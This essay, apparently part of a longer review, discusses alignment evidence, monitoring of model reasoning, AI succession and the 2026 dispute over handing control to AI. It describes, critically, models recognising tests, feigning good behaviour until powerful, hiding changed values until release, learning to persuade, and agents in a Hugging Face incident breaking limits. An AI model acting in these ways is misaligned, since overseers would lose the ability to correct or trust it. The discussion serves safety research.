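Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a company weighs such evidence. It draws partly on Anthropic's alignment tests and partly on experience with earlier models to argue that severe, undetected misalignment in a model's general behaviour is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so the case depends heavily on the misalignment being absent. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise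 tests more often than Anthropic believes.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

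Of the reasons for reassurance, only AI systems' limited ability is certain to disappear with progress. METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI has checked its models mainly by reading their reasoning. It tries not to reward or penalise that reasoning, so that the models have no incentive to disguise it. Pachocki says this is getting harder because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to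 supervise many of those messages.

He also judges GPT-6 Astra to be significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and he hopes to improve monitoring by training monitors that read a network's internal activity. But he thinks being able to check whether alignment methods work is now arguably more important than the methods themselves. Without such checks, developers could not tell a better-aligned model from one that had only become better at passing their tests.

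### From safe tests to dangerous situations

Even if a model never recognised a test, superintelligent agents might still become able to disempower humanity, and they might be motivated to do so once they could. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) bases his version of the alignment problem on these two claims in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*. He asks people who doubt the first claim to consider the second separately, because if the first turned out to be true, everyone would be relying on the agents' motives.

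Developers can't safely test the second claim directly, because if they gave an agent a real chance to take control and it accepted, they might be unable to correct it. They can give it a fake chance to take control, or a real chance to do something minor, and see whether it refuses. They then have to predict its behaviour in the dangerous situation from its behaviour in these safe ones, and the prediction has to be right the first time.

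Engineers make similar predictions when they open a bridge that has never carried a full load of traffic. They can do this because they understand how steel behaves under weights they haven't tried. Pachocki says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how AI models generalise, and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. As an example of training carrying over unevenly, he cites the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that were just as much in the spirit of their training.

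Developers could give each new system slightly more freedom than the last and watch for trouble. This helps if a system's behaviour changes gradually as its options grow, but fails if the system pretends to be well behaved until it has enough power to stop, as Byrnes expects. Anthropic also lists sudden changes in models' abilities and tendencies as a limitation of its own case.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and formerly chief scientist of AISI, expects several fundamental disputes about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim that the number is precise, but uses it to express that these disputes are unresolved. He therefore argues for a pause in AI development now.

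Irving's case for a pause is weaker if serious but survivable failures come first and people respond to them. The Hugging Face incident offers some hope that people will respond. Less than two months after it, Pachocki called for shared safety standards and said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the standards were in place. But people could respond only because they had found out what the agents were doing and could still stop them.

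## Whether values can be learned from experience, and whether they should be human ones

The argument assumes that a system should aim at what people want, which not everyone accepts. A system that has surpassed people at Go and mathematics might surpass them at ethics too, and it would then seem odd to hold it to its makers' moral views.

This hope combines two claims. The first is that a self-taught system could learn what people value, which is easy to accept. The second is that learning this would lead the system to share those values.

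### Knowing what people value and valuing it

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes's example of Ahmed in the ice cream queue shows the gap between the two claims. An agent that watches Ahmed learns facts but gains no new desire, and Byrnes argues that understanding Ahmed's mind better would not change this. Hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets want without gaining a desire to help them.

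Over a year, a health assistant might learn that its user dreads depending on her children. If the assistant cared about her, it could use this knowledge to plan exercises that would keep her independent, but if it aimed at a high score, it could use this knowledge to frighten her before each fitness test.

Sutton is more hopeful, and argues in IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い* that people should raise AI systems as they raise children, who learn kindness, fairness and cooperation when adults demonstrate them. Byrnes would answer that children copy people because they want to, and choose whom to copy. A child may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does. Seeing people behave well would have no such effect on an AI system without social drives.

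A commenter on Byrnes's essay gave imitation a larger role, arguing that people mostly carry out strategies that evolution and culture have already produced and add only a little learning of their own. An agent would therefore have to inherit its concern for the world through its design or by imitation. Byrnes and the commenter disagree about how people learn, but neither thinks that an agent's own trial and error is enough.

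### Whether ethics has anything like winning a game

AlphaZero improved because the rules of each game decided who had won. To improve at ethics in the same way, a system would need something to play that role. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, sort the possible targets into four groups:

| Target | Example | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological | What people prefer, or would prefer if fully informed | People disagree, and some are sadists |
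| Procedural | The result of a referendum | Somebody has to choose the procedure |
| Directly moral | Acting with compassion and wisdom | Philosophers dispute the principles, and nobody can easily measure them |
| Indirectly moral | Whatever the true moral theory requires | The system has to work out the theory |

Human preferences are the easiest alignment target to measure, and technical proposals often use them. Dale and Saad point out that being easy to measure doesn't make them the right target. They think humanity's moral record suggests that a system aligned with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

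Only the last target would let a system go far beyond people's moral views, and it has nothing like a final score. A system could generate millions of moral arguments by debating copies of itself, but something would have to decide which were good. If people decided, the system might learn to persuade them, as Wen's models did.

Suppose an AI system has designed several successful drugs and proved theorems that no mathematician could prove. It then argues that parents are wrong to favour their own children over strangers' children, because natural selection would have given parents this preference whether or not it was justified. Most people reject the conclusion.

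### If there are moral truths to discover

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, the system may have made a discovery, and widespread rejection of it proves little, since many societies once accepted slavery. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that if realism is true, the drives a system starts with matter less than whether it can find moral truths and be motivated by them. These are separate requirements, because a system could discover that cruelty is wrong and have no wish to avoid it.

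The system's scientific record only modestly supports its conclusion. The record suggests that the system reasons carefully and knows the likely effects of treating all children alike. But no experiment can test whether favouring one's own children is permissible, the way a drug trial can test a chemist's claim about a drug.

The system's argument is what philosophers call an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad explain the idea with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns she was given the pill has lost her reason for holding the belief, though she should not conclude that it is false. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection takes the place of the pill. The claim is that selection shaped people's values and that it favours whatever helps genes to spread, whether or not it is true.

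Philosophers disagree about how much this argument undermines. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that it undercuts selfish values but not impartial concern for everyone. That would support the system's conclusion. Sharon Street argues that it threatens every value if moral truths are independent of what people think. The system would then have no more reason to trust impartiality than parental love. The system could also apply the argument to its own values, because people shaped them through training, and natural selection shaped those people.

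### If values depend on the drives one starts with

Byrnes thinks that people learn what is the case through observation and reasoning, but that all their beliefs about what ought to be the case come from their social and moral instincts. Good moral philosophy combines the two. On this view, the first question about the system's announcement is what the system originally cared about. If it had human-like compassion, people might reach the same conclusion with more thought. If it had learned only to raise a hospital's survival figures, parents could learn very little about how to live from its conclusion.

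Byrnes infers from this that if human reasoning and instincts can lead people somewhere good, they could do the same for an AI system that had both. He adds that designers might even be able to weaken the system's desire for status. He calls this approach a least bad option because the future would depend on a single system.

Street's own answer is constructivism, which holds that moral facts are whatever a suitable process of reflection would produce from people's actual attitudes. The system would then be right if fully informed parents would come to agree with it. This makes people's judgment part of the test, though the system would probably be the one informing them. Their present opinions could still be wrong. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong. If she would drop that belief after learning how it evolved, then on this view it was already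 mistaken.

### Recognising good moral reasoning

The commenter on Byrnes's essay who raised realism worried that nobody understands what makes philosophical reasoning correct. The commenter argued that people can be fairly confident that some humans make progress in philosophy, but have no such grounds for confidence in an AI system, which might learn to produce arguments that are persuasive rather than correct. Byrnes agreed about language models, which he would not trust to go far beyond the philosophy in their training text, but he was defending a future system that would reason by the same steps as a human brain.

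Even reflection guided by human instincts may lead to different conclusions. Byrnes found it hard to believe that any amount of thought would make him accept a future without friendship or compassion. The commenter thought it plausible that people would end up wanting their brains' reward systems stimulated directly, perhaps with artificial friends, and also feared that people and AI systems might both decide to be selfish and cooperate only with the powerful. That would be disastrous for people if they had already handed over power.

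The commenter therefore wanted developers either to wait, possibly for centuries, until philosophers settle the nature of ethics or to find a plan that works whichever view is right. Dale and Saad come closer to the second option, arguing that a system should err towards changing its values too little when it encounters a debunking argument. Responding badly to such arguments could make almost any powerful system dangerous, though responding well would not make a dangerous system safe.

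Trying to keep the arguments from a system would probably fail, because the system could find them online, or notice that somebody had removed them and wonder why. Dale and Saad also warn that a system might meet an argument in training, change its mind and hide this until after its release. They compare such a system to a child in a strict religious home who puts off exploring her doubts until she leaves.

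One proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In a suggested test, three copies of GPT-4 would read invented evidence that evolution alone explains why people think premature death is bad. They would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If each member had a 20% chance of accepting a bad argument, and their errors were independent, all three would accept it 0.8% of the time. But copies of one model may well make the same errors, which could raise the figure to nearly 20%.

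Under any of these views, the sensible response to the system's announcement is to let it publish the argument but not act on the conclusion. Parents lose some time finding out if it is right, but the harm could be hard to undo if it is wrong and in control of hospitals or schools.

### Sutton's case for succession

Sutton thinks people should worry less about keeping control. Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, asked him about succession, meaning that AI systems would take over from people as the most powerful beings. Sutton gave a four-part argument that this will happen:

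1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI systems or to people augmented by AI, and that the results could be good or bad, but he encourages people to feel positive about it. Plants, animals and people make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people design AI systems, which could then design others. Sutton regards this shift from copying to design as one of the great stages of the universe, following the formation of stars, planets and life. He thinks people can choose whether to see AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

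According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that people should consider the systems' freedom and autonomy now. Dale and Saad similarly suggest that if an AI system's interests matter morally, it may be owed some say in its own values, and aligning it could violate its rights. Nobody knows whether any AI system has such interests. Even if some do, a right to autonomy would not entitle them to control other people's lives.

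Patel objected that kinship did not reassure him, since Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand them the future. Sutton replied that most people already have almost no influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and that he is open to change because humanity's record is poor. Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that he would want to know which kind he was getting. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled to get their way because they were here first. He would rather they worked on their own families and goals than fought over the fate of the universe.

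Patel then suggested treating AI systems as good parents treat children, by teaching them honesty and integrity without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether everyone can agree on any values. Patel doubted it but thought parents manage without such agreement. Sutton accepted that people might pass on general principles, and added that any change should be voluntary. This is a large concession, because a system that seized power would fail Sutton's own test, so developers would still have to build systems that respected a refusal.

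Byrnes mainly objects that more powerful groups don't always cooperate with weaker ones. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans to mutual benefit, but they gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking their land. Working adults could likewise rob their retired parents, but they love them, so they don't. Byrnes thinks Sutton overlooks the option of building systems that care about people, because Sutton sees only the options of building superintelligence as fast as possible or banning it forever under a world dictatorship. He doesn't think Sutton wants people to die out.

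Sutton's remarks about safety fit that reading. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he says that many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control, which he thinks would stifle cooperation. He prefers "decentralised cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals benefit one another. But one of Byrnes's commenters pointed out that selfish agents trade peacefully only while fighting would do them serious harm and property is hard to seize, and advanced AI could change both conditions.

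Some people go further than Sutton. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the news site Vox, which defines successionists as people who believe that AI systems could become our moral superiors and that aligning them with human values is therefore wrong. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AI systems. Nobody has a way to tell whether AI systems are morally better than people, or blissful, which anyone would need to know before handing over the world to them on these grounds.

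### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies began to argue publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent systems. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described the prospect in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving his own views. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest money better than people can. Human managers only slow the company down, so competition pushes its owners to stop managing it. If this happened everywhere, people would lose control of the economy without anyone deciding that they should. Ball says many in the industry silently expect this.

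Ball opposes it, arguing that people built civilisation and so are entitled to keep directing it, an attitude he calls "human chauvinism". The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with his conclusion but criticises him for giving no account of virtue or value to support it. The criticism is fair, because having built something may give people a claim to it but doesn't show that they will run it well.

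Mills (2026) reported in Axios on November 25 that some Anthropic employees favoured handing control to AI (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek the same day that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected any suggestion that he favoured this (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

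| Party | Stated view |
| --- | --- |
| Some Anthropic employees, according to Mills's sources | Humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems |
| Anthropic | Amodei has often argued for human control, and the company trains Claude not to undermine oversight |
| Amodei | AI should never govern people, but it can often complete whole tasks, within limits |
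| Alexandr Wang, head of AI at Meta | Society should not accept a "handover" to AI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | A gradual handover is a "terrible idea" |
| Elon Musk | Superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors" |

Mills also cited Amodei's remark in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though Amodei has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they decide less well. In his reply, Amodei compared government by AI to autocracy, which he would oppose even if it were more efficient. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed. Axios stood by its report.

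The two accounts are compatible, since some of Amodei's employees may hold a view he rejects. Zvi Mowshowitz found that the reply matched Amodei's earlier public statements. The closest he found to a contrary view was an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful but doesn't always hold. People can compare self-driving cars with human drivers by counting deaths, because almost everyone agrees that fewer is better. A system that decides which patients get the last intensive-care beds is also completing a task, but it has to weigh a child's life against a grandmother's, and if every hospital used it, it would in effect be governing by making law.

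In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, even if perfectly aligned, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control. It left society to decide how large the gap should be. Amodei wants limits on AI systems that build their successors without meaningful human supervision, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he didn't say where to set them. The same article quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, which says that each new Claude model directly speeds up development of the next.

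Mowshowitz thinks that none of the companies has a workable alternative to a handover, and that the only one he knows of is not building superintelligence. Ball's imaginary company helps to explain why, since its owners could all sincerely oppose a handover and each could still lose business by being the first to keep a person in charge.
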